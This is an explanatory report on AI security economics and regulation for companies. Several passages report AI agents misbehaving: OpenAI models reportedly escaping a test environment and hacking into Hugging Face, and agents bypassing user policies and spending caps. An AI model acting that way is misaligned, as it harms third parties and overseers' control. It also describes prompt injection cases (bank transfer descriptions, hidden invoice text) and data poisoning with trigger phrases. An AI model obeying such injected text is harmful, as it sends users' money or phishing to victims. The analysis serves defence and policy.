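# Should large companies be required or guided to invest more in AI security, and by which standards?

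## AI security, large companies and the ways to influence their spending

AI security means protecting AI models, their data and the systems around them from deliberate theft, tampering, manipulation or disruption. Companies that build or use AI mostly decide for themselves how much to spend on this protection. When they spend too little, customers, other companies or the public can bear part of the resulting loss. Governments can leave the decision to companies, guide it with voluntary standards, or impose binding requirements. Voluntary standards are published practices that no law obliges a company to follow. Binding requirements are enforced by a public authority, which can penalize a company or withdraw a permission.

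Much of AI security is ordinary cybersecurity, such as controlling access, patching software and locking server rooms. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, classes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. AI also adds new things to protect. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The training data determines what the model learns. Prompts, the text a model receives, often include standing instructions from the company that runs it. Connecting a model to tools such as email, databases and payment systems makes it an agent, which can act as well as answer. All of this runs on chips, networks and data centres that an attacker can break into or shut down.

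### Three attacks on AI systems

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker may not need to break into anything, because developers collect much of their data from public web pages that outsiders can edit. As few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave whenever a chosen phrase appears in a prompt. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, if at all. It therefore asks them to record where and when they obtained public data, so that they can check later reports of poisoning against those records.

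In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes instructions in the transfer's description field. When the victim later asks the bank's assistant to show recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records, the model treats the description as a command, and a convincing phishing message appears inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for the security company that ran the test, and they report no real theft. But criminals do use the technique. *Indirect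 Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

Weight theft occurs when an outside hacker or an employee copies a model's weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer cannot switch the copy off.

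Distillation, which is easily confused with weight theft, means training a new model on a stronger model's answers without taking its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The difference matters for spending because securing the weights and limiting how many questions a customer can ask each address only one of these threats.

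### What AI security leaves out

People also use "AI security" to refer to attacks made with AI, such as phishing emails that a criminal writes with a chatbot. A company can suffer these attacks without using any AI itself. In a draft guide, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has separate headings for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI.

Harmful behaviour by the AI itself is a separate problem, usually called AI safety. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm to people, infrastructure, legal rights or property. The reporting scheme built on that definition also records the attacker's intent, and its designers do not count a merely unethical use of AI as a security incident,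 because it has no attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also distinguishes unintended failures, including misaligned objectives, from deliberate attacks.

Accidental failures and deliberate attacks call for different work. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, separates them because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. If an agent mishandles one message in a million, that might be an excellent accident rate, but an attacker who finds that message can send it repeatedly.

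Some incidents fall on both sides of the line. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had attacked OpenAI, so for OpenAI this was harmful behaviour by its AI, but for Hugging Face it was an intrusion. Isolated test environments, narrow permissions and good logs help against both thieves and runaway agents. Partly because of this overlap, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider definition, which includes containing potentially malicious agents, using AI in cyber defence, and testing whether models help hackers. The narrow definition works better for a question about company budgets, because almost any spending on computers or AI research could count under the wide one.

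### Frontier developers and deployers

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, builds models at or near the highest level of capability available. A deployer uses AI in its products or operations, whoever built the model. Large deployers include banks, hospitals, retailers and airlines. One company can be both, as Google is when it puts its own Gemini models into its email service. Rules that refer only to "developers" can also cover more companies than their drafters intend. ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts a model as a Developer, which would include a supermarket chain that adjusts a purchased model to its own product list.

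What a frontier developer stands to lose is mainly the value of its weights. Gekker and colleagues put the research investment behind them at billions of dollars, and a rival with a stolen copy gets the result for the price of the theft. (Several of these authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict that the paper discloses, though this particular figure hardly depends on it.)

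People outside an AI company may lose more from a security failure than the company itself. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines frontier models partly by the elevated risks they pose if someone misuses, steals or compromises them. It cites Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that it could not rule out that its newest model would help someone develop biological weapons. The victims of such a weapon would mostly be people with no connection to the company. After the Hugging Face intrusion, an expert told CBS News, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, that "what happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside of them." The developers accept at least part of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the companies'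 published policies, found that each company promises to protect the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves.

A deployer usually has no model weights worth stealing, because it rents its model or downloads a publicly available one. It can still lose money, confidential records, working systems and its customers' trust. Its customers can lose savings and privacy, and its business partners can receive forged orders or payments from a system they had good reason to trust. One such failure does less damage than the theft of a frontier model might, but there are thousands of large deployers, and they increasingly give their AI agents significant authority.

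The example bank, a hypothetical large retail bank, illustrates the deployer's position. It rents a model from a frontier developer and has built a customer service agent on it. The agent reads customers' messages and attachments, looks up their accounts, and can freeze a card, change a postal address or make a payment. In this example, a customer forwards a tradesman's invoice and asks the agent to pay it. The invoice contains an instruction to send the money to a different account, written in white on a white background so that the customer doesn't see it. At bunq the attacker still needed the victim to fall for a phishing message, but here the agent can send the money without that step.

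The weakness in this invented example is real. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models as agents, and nine of them bypassed policies that users had set and lifted the caps on spending, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The bank also cannot solve the problem just by buying security products. Mick McNeil, who runs the vendor Deliverance AI, said that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection and that banks stay accountable when their agents fail, according to Constantin's *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (2026). Vendors benefit from placing responsibility with their customers, but ETSI supports McNeil's technical point, warning that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies.

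### What counts as investment

The most obvious AI security expenses are staff and equipment. A company hires security engineers and trains its other employees. It pays for controls such as separate environments for training models, limits on who can access the weights, and agents that have only the permissions they need. Before release, it pays testers, ideally outsiders with the right skills, to attack the system. After release, it pays people to read the logs and maintains an incident response plan. Many companies skip the early steps. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey, cited by Gekker and colleagues, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before using them.

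Security work can also delay a release, and security budgets don't include the resulting losses. A frontier developer that holds back a model for two months to finish its defences loses two months of sales and perhaps its position against competitors. Mitch and colleagues note that developers may see security as a constraint that slows them down, and that former employees have described a lax approach driven by the wish to avoid delay. Deployers face similar losses when they restrict a product. If the example bank makes its agent wait for the customer to confirm every new payee, the control costs almost nothing to build, but the agent becomes slower and customers may like it less.

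A company's security budget is a poor measure of how much it does to secure its AI. One company can spend heavily on monitoring software that nobody checks, while another can make itself much safer at little expense by not connecting its AI agent to the payment system. A rule that fixed security spending at a share of revenue would favor the first company, even though the second is safer.

### From guidance to approval

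Public authorities have seven main instruments for changing what companies do. They run here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What the authority does | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Publishes recommended practices | Nothing directly |
| Certification | Runs or backs a scheme in which assessors check companies that apply | It has no certificate to show customers |
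| Purchasing conditions | Buys only from suppliers that meet a standard | It loses government business |
| Disclosure | Obliges companies to publish their practices or report incidents | Penalties for silence, though not for weak security |
| Liability | Lets injured people recover their losses in court | Damages, once harm has happened and a claimant has proved the case |
| Minimum controls | Orders particular protections or results and checks for them | Fines, orders to correct, suspension |
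| Approval before release | Forbids release until officials have accepted the security | It cannot sell the product |

The order is only approximate. Losing government contracts could hurt a defence supplier far more than a modest fine would, and liability has little effect when nobody can link a stolen model to the harm it caused. The instruments can also be combined. A safe harbour, for instance, reduces the legal liability of companies that followed a recognised standard, which gives a voluntary standard some of the force of law. Certification and purchasing conditions fall between voluntary and mandatory measures. Companies can choose whether to take part, but those that do must follow the rules or lose the benefit.

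Mitch and colleagues compare four such arrangements for frontier developers. They rate security as low under self-regulation with government help, medium-low under an industry-run certificate, medium under conditions for federal use, and high under government-enforced standards, which would also burden the industry most. Under those standards, a developer would register its model, assess itself, receive a risk tier, and submit a security plan for official review, approval and inspection. The ratings are informed judgements. The team studied security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, but found too little public data to say firmly which approach produces the best security.

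Some American states have already legislated for frontier developers. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and asks Congress to build a national framework on what they share. A company that faces several state laws has its own reasons to want a single federal one, but the proposal means that a leading developer accepts some binding rules in principle.

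### Three ways to write a requirement

Any instrument for influencing security spending has to set out what a company should do. A prescriptive requirement specifies the measure and how to carry it out. An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and leaves the method to the company. A risk-based requirement, which Mitch and colleagues call risk-informed, matches the protection to the threats a particular company faces and the harm a failure could do. Many schemes combine these types, and a voluntary standard can be much more prescriptive than a law.

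A prescriptive rule might require the example bank to ask the customer for confirmation in the app before the agent pays anyone new. An outcome-based rule might require the bank to ensure that no text in a message or attachment can cause a payment the customer did not authorise, but let the bank choose how. A risk-based rule might set light requirements while the agent only answers questions and much stricter ones once it can move money.

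Inspectors can check a prescriptive rule easily, and companies know when they have met it. Critics often complain that companies then stop thinking about security. A prescriptive rule can also suit a site badly. Mitch and colleagues describe a university building that holds dangerous chemicals, where a mandatory perimeter fence would enclose half an open campus and a lock on the building would do more good. Flexible rules avoid this, but they need company staff who can write a credible plan and officials who can judge it.

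AI complicates both options. Attack methods change quickly, so a rule that names a particular filter may be out of date before the first inspection. The outcome-based rule for the bank, read literally, requires a guarantee that no vendor can give as long as the agent can pay anyone. A more workable version would be written on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and would limit the damage, for example by capping how much money the agent can move without a person's approval.

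## Why a company may spend too little on security

A company has reason to stop spending on security when another dollar would save it less than a dollar. If others bear part of the damage from a breach, the company will stop too early from their point of view. Gordon and Loeb gave a formula for when a company should stop, based on its own losses, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), and most later work on the subject builds on it.

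### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model describes a company that protects one set of information against one threat over a single period. The potential loss, L, is the money a successful attack would cost the company, multiplied by the probability of an attack. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack gets through the defences already in place. If the company adds no defences, its expected loss is vL.

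The company then chooses an amount z to spend on further security. S(z, v) is the probability that an attack still succeeds after that spending. Gordon and Loeb assume that a perfectly safe system stays safe at any level of spending, and that with no spending the probability stays at v. They also assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before, so that the risk approaches zero but never reaches it. One simple family of functions meets these conditions:

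S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. The rest of this section uses β = 1. If α is also 1 and z is in millions of dollars, the first million halves the probability of a breach, and the next two million halve it again.

The company wants the lowest total of expected loss and security bill, S·L + z:

Total cost = vL / (αz + 1) + z

When z rises by a dollar, the bill rises by a dollar and the expected loss falls by αvL / (αz + 1)² dollars. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

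(αz + 1)² = αvL

Taking the square root and rearranging gives the best level of spending, z∗:

z∗ = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If αvL is 1 or less, the company does best to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save less than it costs.

### What the example bank would spend

Suppose the example bank's payment agent has a vulnerability of 0.5, α is 1, and the bank's own potential loss is 20 (amounts are invented and in millions of dollars). The expected loss is 10. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, so the bank should spend about 2.16. That cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to about 16%. Halving that chance would cost another 3.16 but save the bank only 1.58 in expected losses, so a well-run bank would knowingly accept a chance of about 16%.

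Larger potential losses justify more spending, but the spending does not keep pace:

| Potential loss (L) | Expected loss before spending (vL) | Best spending (z∗) | Spending as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 20 | 10 | 2.16 | 22% |
| 80 | 40 | 5.32 | 13% |
| 800 | 400 | 19 | 5% |

The share peaks at 25%, when αvL equals 4, then falls because spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss. This is a reason not to require every large company to spend a fixed percentage on security. If a regulator applied the second row's 25% to the company in the last row, that company would have to spend 100 when 19 was enough.

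The falling share depends on the assumption that a million dollars reduces risk by the same amount at a large company as at a small one. This is roughly true of a payment check that the bank's engineers write once and apply to every account, but much less true of training staff or vetting suppliers, which cost more as a company grows. If α were inversely proportional to L, αvL would stay constant, and so would the best spending as a share of the loss. Most companies probably lie between these two cases, so a single percentage would still be wrong for many of them, though by less than the table suggests.

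Gordon and Loeb also studied a family of functions, S = v^(αz + 1), in which very weak systems are extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and a low value of α, spending is worthwhile only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, nearly every attack gets through, and a realistic sum hardly changes the odds. An agent that reads whatever strangers send it may be in that range. The bank would then gain little from adding another filter. It would gain more from capping the agent's payments, which lowers L without changing v. The original model doesn't include this option, because it assumes that spending can only make a breach less likely.

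### The 37% rule and its exceptions

For both families of functions, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. (The number e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms.) To see where this figure comes from in a simple case, suppose every extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that S = v·e^(−cz) for a constant c. Minimising the total cost as before shows that the best spending is ln(x)/x of the expected loss, where x = cvL. This share is largest when x = e, where it equals 1/e.

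The 37% rule sets an upper limit, and managers who treat it as a target will usually overspend. It also assumes that the company already has some security in place, so that new spending brings no fixed costs, and that the loss would not be catastrophic. The company must also be risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome; a company that fears large losses should spend more. Gordon and Loeb state that they did not intend the model for national or public assets. An executive at a frontier developer who cited the rule to limit the budget for protecting a dangerous model's weights would be applying it outside the limits they set.

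Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that meets their conditions. It does not. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered threats that a company can eliminate completely by spending a fixed sum b:

S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k, for spending below b

As the company's spending nears b, each additional dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk, so further spending is still worthwhile. With k just above 2, optimal spending is close to 50% of the expected loss, and a small adjustment makes the function meet the original conditions. If the second derivative of S no longer has to be continuous, k can approach 1 and optimal spending can approach 100% of the expected loss. Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Hausken, whose functions departed further from the original model.

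However, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to a large class of functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article on the model. The key property is log-convexity, which means that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Whether real defences behave this way is an empirical question, as Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) note in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, citing an earlier review. Gordon and Loeb chose their first family of functions for its simple form and did not fit it to data on attacks.

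Krutilla and colleagues also dropped the single-period assumption. Equipment, software and trained staff last for years, so a company can spread their cost. Their first-order condition replaces the 1 in the original with r + δ, where r is the return the company could earn elsewhere and δ is the share of the protection's value lost each year. If the bank's potential loss of 20 million dollars recurs every year, r is 10% and δ is 30%, the bank should hold security worth √(10/0.4) − 1, or 4 million dollars, and spend 1.2 million a year replacing what wears out. That is more protection than in the one-period model, at a lower yearly cost. But defences against AI attacks may lose their value quickly. If the whole purchase became worthless within a year, the best amount would drop back to about 2 million.

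### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's choice that falls on others. Suppose a successful attack on the bank's agent would cost others 60, on top of the bank's own loss of 20. Those others might be customers who never get their money back, tradesmen whose payments went to a thief, or other banks that passed the money on. The potential loss to society is then 80, and the best level of spending for society is √40 − 1, or about 5.32.

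| Millions of dollars, rounded | Bank spends 2.16 | Bank spends 5.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 16% | 8% |
| Expected loss to the bank | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| Expected loss to others | 9.49 | 4.74 |
| Security bill | 2.16 | 5.32 |
| Total cost to society | 14.81 | 11.65 |

The additional spending would leave society 3.16 better off and the bank 1.58 worse off. When the bank stops spending, another dollar would save it one dollar and everyone else three dollars. Nobody at the bank has been careless or miscalculated, so better information about its own risks would not change its decision. A large enough fine or a duty to compensate the victims would change it.

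Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, later added externalities to the model in work included in a report to the US Department of Homeland Security. If the 37% ceiling applies to all losses together, the ceiling for society rises with every dollar of harm to others. Once external losses are more than 1.72 (e − 1) times the company's own, the ceiling exceeds the company's entire expected loss. In the bank's case the factor is 3, so the ceiling is about 14.7, compared with an expected private loss of 10. The best amount for society is only 5.32, but no private company would consider spending near that ceiling. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) report that the executives they interviewed gave externalities little if any weight.

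### Customers who cannot see what they are paying for

Many of the people who would share that loss of 60 are the bank's own customers. They could in principle leave for a safer bank or pay a higher fee for better protection, but they cannot tell which bank is safer.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues (2022), models such a market. An attacker first picks a method, which determines who bears the losses. Ransomware that halts a firm mostly hurts the firm, while theft from accounts hurts its clients. Firms then decide how much to spend on security and what fee to charge. Clients choose a firm after seeing the fees but not the security. Finally, the attacker chooses how much effort, a, to make and succeeds with probability a/(a + s), where s is the firm's security.

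In this market, firms spend nothing on security and every attack succeeds. A firm that protected its clients better would have to charge more, and clients would have no reason to believe that the higher fee bought them anything. The attacker foresees this and targets the clients. Real banks do spend on security, partly because they have their own money to lose, so the result is best read as showing that firms face pressure to spend too little.

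Independent security ratings can lead firms to invest more in security even when no firm buys one. If attackers targeted only clients, firms would buy ratings and compete on safety. To prevent this, attackers shift just enough of the losses onto firms that no firm finds a rating worth buying, and the firms then invest somewhat more to protect themselves. Suppose the attacker can keep everything stolen, a unit of security costs one unit of money, and a rating adds a third to that cost. Attacks then succeed 100% of the time when ratings are unavailable and 75% of the time when they are available. If clients could see security directly, the figure would be 50%, and reducing it further would cost more than it saved.

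Ahnert and colleagues find two rules that reach the 50% result even when clients cannot observe a firm's security. A regulator can set a publicly known minimum level of security, equal to what clients would choose to pay for if they could observe it. Or the regulator can make the firm liable for all its clients' losses, so that it bears the loss whichever target the attacker picks. The minimum requires a regulator who knows the right level. Liability leaves that judgement to the firm, but it works only if clients can prove their losses and the firm pays in full. In 2017, hackers stole the records of 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax. Most of those people probably never suffered identity theft, but the settlement set aside only about $2.89 per person, while the average case of identity theft that year cost $1,038.

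A firm can also accept liability voluntarily, as some credit card issuers do. If the example bank promised to refund any payment its agent made on a forged instruction, customers would not need to know anything about its filters. This solution, like the model as a whole, covers only people who deal with the firm. Someone harmed by a criminal using a stolen AI model never chose the developer and has no fee to withhold, so they could not influence the developer's security even if they could see it perfectly.

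### Free-riding between connected companies

Companies also depend on each other's security. Suppose the example bank and a payments company share a connection, and each has a weakness that would cost 3 million dollars to fix. Each weakness causes an expected loss of 2 million to its owner and 2 million to the other company. Fixing one saves 4 million in total but only 2 million for the company that pays, so neither company does it, and each has an expected loss of 4 million. If both paid for the fix, each would spend only 3 million. If only one paid, the other would have an expected loss of just 2 million, so each has a reason to let the other pay, which economists call free-riding.

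The Conficker worm exploited this pattern on a large scale, infecting between 9 and 15 million computers at its peak in early 2009. It did little harm to an infected machine but used it to attack others. Many of the machines were in call centres and large offices, where removing the worm cost more than leaving it in place. Nearly four years after its release, 1.7 million machines were still infected, according to *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security* by Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams.

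Pym and colleagues add a less obvious link, which exists even between companies with no technical connection. In their model, attackers keep joining until the expected reward from an attack equals its cost. When one company improves its defences, the average attack pays less and some attackers give up, which benefits every potential target. That company counts only its own benefit, so it spends too little on security.

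This conclusion depends on attackers being unable to tell strong targets from weak ones, which Pym and colleagues assume for simplicity. That assumption fits an attacker who hides instructions on a web page and waits for any AI agent to read them. But thieves who want a frontier model's weights can choose their target, and can try another developer if the first is too difficult. Better security at one company then increases the risk to others, and companies could even overspend to look less attractive than the rest. The public may gain little from this, because a thief who would accept any of several similar models only has to defeat the worst-protected developer.

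### Developers in a race

Frontier developers pay for security partly in time. Suppose each dollar spent on protecting weights also delays a release enough to lose three dollars in sales. A dollar of security then really costs four, and the Gordon–Loeb formula becomes:

z∗ = (√(αvL/4) − 1) / α

The developer will protect its weights as if they were worth a quarter of their true value. With v = 0.5, α = 1 and a potential loss of 80, it would spend 2.16 instead of 5.32.

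How much society loses from a delay depends on what the developer's customers do. If they go without the product, society loses too, and the developer is right to count the lost sales. If they buy a similar model from a competitor, the competitor gains most of what the developer loses and society loses little, but the developer still counts all of its lost sales. Every developer might accept a two-month delay if its competitors did the same, but none wants to be the only one that waits. A rule that delayed them all equally would remove that disadvantage, except against foreign competitors it did not cover.

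Racing also gives developers a reason to spend more. As competition gets closer, a lead becomes worth more, and a developer loses more if a rival gets a copy of its weights. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. In RAND's study, former employees describe lax security, which fits the argument that racing reduces security spending, but their accounts cannot show how much security the companies gave up.

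### Does an externality prove that the market has failed?

Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, argues that observers are too quick to infer a market failure from an externality. A market fails only when people don't make a trade that would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and people often find a way to make such trades. Economists long used beekeepers and apple growers as a standard example of market failure, because bees pollinate orchards and the growers supposedly pay nothing for it. Steven Cheung then asked beekeepers and growers, and found that growers routinely pay for pollination. Informal pressure can also work. Internet providers use trusted personal contacts to get each other to deal with infected machines, and a provider that ignores such requests risks retaliation.

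Dourado's most useful point is that outsiders can benefit greatly from a company's security spending yet gain nothing if it spends more. Economists call this an inframarginal externality. Suppose the first million the bank spends removes all danger to outsiders, and the bank would spend two million for its own sake. Forcing it to spend a third million would do nothing for outsiders. Dourado argues that private owners of critical infrastructure, such as financial firms, already have so much to lose that protecting themselves may leave little risk to others. Dourado accepts that utilities whose returns a regulator controls may well underinvest, so the argument does not extend to them. On this view, anyone who wants to regulate other companies should name worthwhile precautions that those companies neglect. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, likewise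 think that regulators still have "substantial homework" to do.

The bank calculation does not answer this objection because it assumes that the same breach harms both the bank and outsiders. Under that assumption, every dollar that protects the bank also protects outsiders, however much the bank has already spent. In practice, the precautions a company buys for itself may not be the ones that other people need.

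For model weights, Dourado's argument is partly right. A developer has a strong private motive to guard its weights because of the research behind them, and the access controls that stop a competitor also stop a terrorist. But the developer's motive is mainly to stop thieves who would compete with it. It might not lose a single customer if a small group used a stolen copy to design a pathogen. Old weights also lose much of their commercial value when the developer releases a better model, but they may remain just as useful to a criminal. Finally, a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so harm to the public beyond that amount adds nothing to the company's private reasons for caution.

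The possible victims of such a theft can't bargain with the developer either, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Bargaining works much better for deployers. The example bank can write security terms into its contract with the company that supplies its model, and its customers can at least look for a bank that promises refunds. The market failure is therefore likely to be worst for the most dangerous frontier models, and smaller for a deployer whose losses fall mainly on itself and people it has contracts with.

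Reputation narrows the gap somewhat. After hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation Network in 2011, the company offered every user $1 million of identity theft insurance, which Dourado takes as a sign that companies feel the cost of a breach. Ahnert and colleagues cite research in which shareholders of hacked companies lost more than the direct costs of the attack. But Gordon and colleagues examined major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and concluded that such breaches usually have no significant long-term effect on a company's finances. The companies raised their security spending immediately after a breach, which suggests that the fear of one had not been enough to make them do so earlier.

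Dourado asked for specific precautions that were being neglected, and these are easier to name for AI agents now than they were for critical infrastructure in 2012. Two obvious candidates are asking customers to confirm every new payee and checking the security of an AI tool before using it. Most organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey had no process for checking AI tools. Someone would still have to show that these measures are worth the slower service. A mandate can also lower security. Gordon and colleagues showed that this happens when a company has a fixed security budget, already spends it well, and is made to spend it differently. Such a rule helps only if it increases the budget or if the people who wrote it know better than the company where the money should go.

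## Whether company size predicts AI security, and where rules set their thresholds

Large companies are better than small ones at ordinary cybersecurity. There is much less evidence that they are better at securing AI, but many security rules apply to companies based on their size.

### What current surveys show

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is based on interviews with 2,112 UK businesses in late 2025. About 31% of the businesses used AI, were adopting it or were actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage AI's risks, another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

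That 24% includes companies that had not started using AI and so had less to protect. Only 21% of all businesses had adopted an AI tool. Even if every company with protective practices was already using AI, no more than about 35% of current users had such practices.

DSIT's main report does not split the 24% by company size. The figure mostly describes very small companies, because the survey represents all UK businesses and, as DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* notes, the overwhelming majority of those are micro or small. The report does show that larger companies use AI more: 45% of large businesses, those with at least 250 employees, had adopted some AI tools, as had 39% of medium ones. It also splits many ordinary precautions by size:

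| Share of UK businesses | Micro (1–9 employees) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff in cybersecurity in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal cybersecurity policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Review the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

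The row on suppliers matters most to deployers, since most of them get their AI from another company. Even among large businesses, fewer than half check their suppliers. The last row does not mean that large companies are less secure, because they are more attractive targets and DSIT suggests that smaller companies may notice fewer attacks. For the same reasons, counting reported AI incidents would be a poor way to compare large and small companies.

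DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) covered 350 businesses by telephone, all of which used AI or planned to. Of the 239 current users, 40% had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% did not know. Among micro businesses, only 31% had such practices. The difference between this 40% and the later 24% does not show that security got worse, because the 2024 figure covers only current users and DSIT deliberately included many medium and large companies without adjusting the results for it.

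The low figure for micro businesses may reflect how they get their AI more than their size. The figure was also 31% for companies that bought AI off the shelf, compared with 63% for those that paid someone else to develop it, although the second group included only 35 companies. Very small companies were less likely than average to commission their own language tools.

The 2024 survey is close to useless for studying large companies because only 43 took part. If about two-thirds of them already used AI, as in the whole sample, any percentage for large AI users would be based on about 29 companies and have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Even that margin assumes a random sample, but only 3% of the businesses that interviewers called completed the survey.

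It is also unclear what companies mean when they say they have or plan AI security practices. When DSIT asked these companies to describe the practices, 29% could not. The most common answer, at 27%, was "firewalls for AI", a vague term that could cover many different measures.

The World Economic Forum's surveys suggest that the share of organisations that check AI tools before using them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. But the Forum surveys executives and security specialists around the world, who are not a random sample of companies, and a company can check a tool and then ignore the result. An employee of a medium-sized company told DSIT's interviewers that the company adopted new customer-management software even after the employee pointed out that it did not support multi-factor authentication.

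### What breaches reveal

Companies can exaggerate their policies more easily than their breaches. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) draws on a study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. About one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for their AI. A year earlier, IBM (2025) had reported 13% and 97% for the same two measures. Prompt injection was among the most expensive types of AI incident, with an average loss of $5.89 million.

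The 92% means little without knowing how many of the other organisations had such controls. IBM also reports that 40% of organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. Taken at face value, these figures imply that out of 100 breached organisations, 40 had controls and one or two of those (4%) suffered an attack on their AI, compared with about 18 of the 60 without controls (31%).

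The real effect is probably smaller, because an organisation whose AI has just been breached is more likely to decide that its controls were not "proper". Every organisation in the sample had also suffered some kind of breach, so the study leaves out companies whose defences worked. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes that the savings IBM links to particular defences are associations, not proven effects. IBM also sells security products, but that gives little reason to doubt the advice to control who can use a system.

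IBM's headline figures do not separate large companies from small ones, but they suggest how size could matter. Incident rates were similar whether an organisation used open-source AI or bought from a vendor. Many of the AI breaches began with familiar weaknesses, such as badly configured cloud services, vulnerable applications and compromised connections between programs. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, found a similar pattern in 32 AI security incidents, many of which stemmed from neglect of ordinary good practice in security and privacy. That collection is small, and companies have good reasons to keep incidents quiet, so it cannot show how common each cause is.

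If ordinary weaknesses cause many AI breaches, large companies should have an advantage. In the UK survey, 96% of large businesses restricted administrator rights, and 73% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, compared with 34% of all businesses. But large companies also connect AI to more systems and customers, and none of these surveys can show which effect is bigger.

### What predicts the number of defences

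*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether company size predicts AI security. The study surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning and counted how many of seven kinds of protection, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, each respondent's organisation had in place. It then used a regression to look for factors that predicted that number.

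Company size did not significantly predict either the number of defences or exposure to attacks. Three other factors predicted the number of defences: past exposure to attacks (p = 0.012), the respondent's estimate of the risk of an attack in the next year (p = 0.013), and AI maturity, meaning how far the organisation had got with putting models into use (p = 0.004). A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong by chance if there were no real relationship.

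This is weak evidence that size makes no difference. Grosse and colleagues planned their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. Only 45 respondents worked for organisations with more than 500 employees. Size might also affect defences indirectly. If large companies tend to have more mature AI, and maturity leads to more defences, a regression that includes both size and maturity can attribute the whole effect to maturity. Counting defences also ignores their quality, so a thorough incident response plan counts the same as one that has been forgotten.

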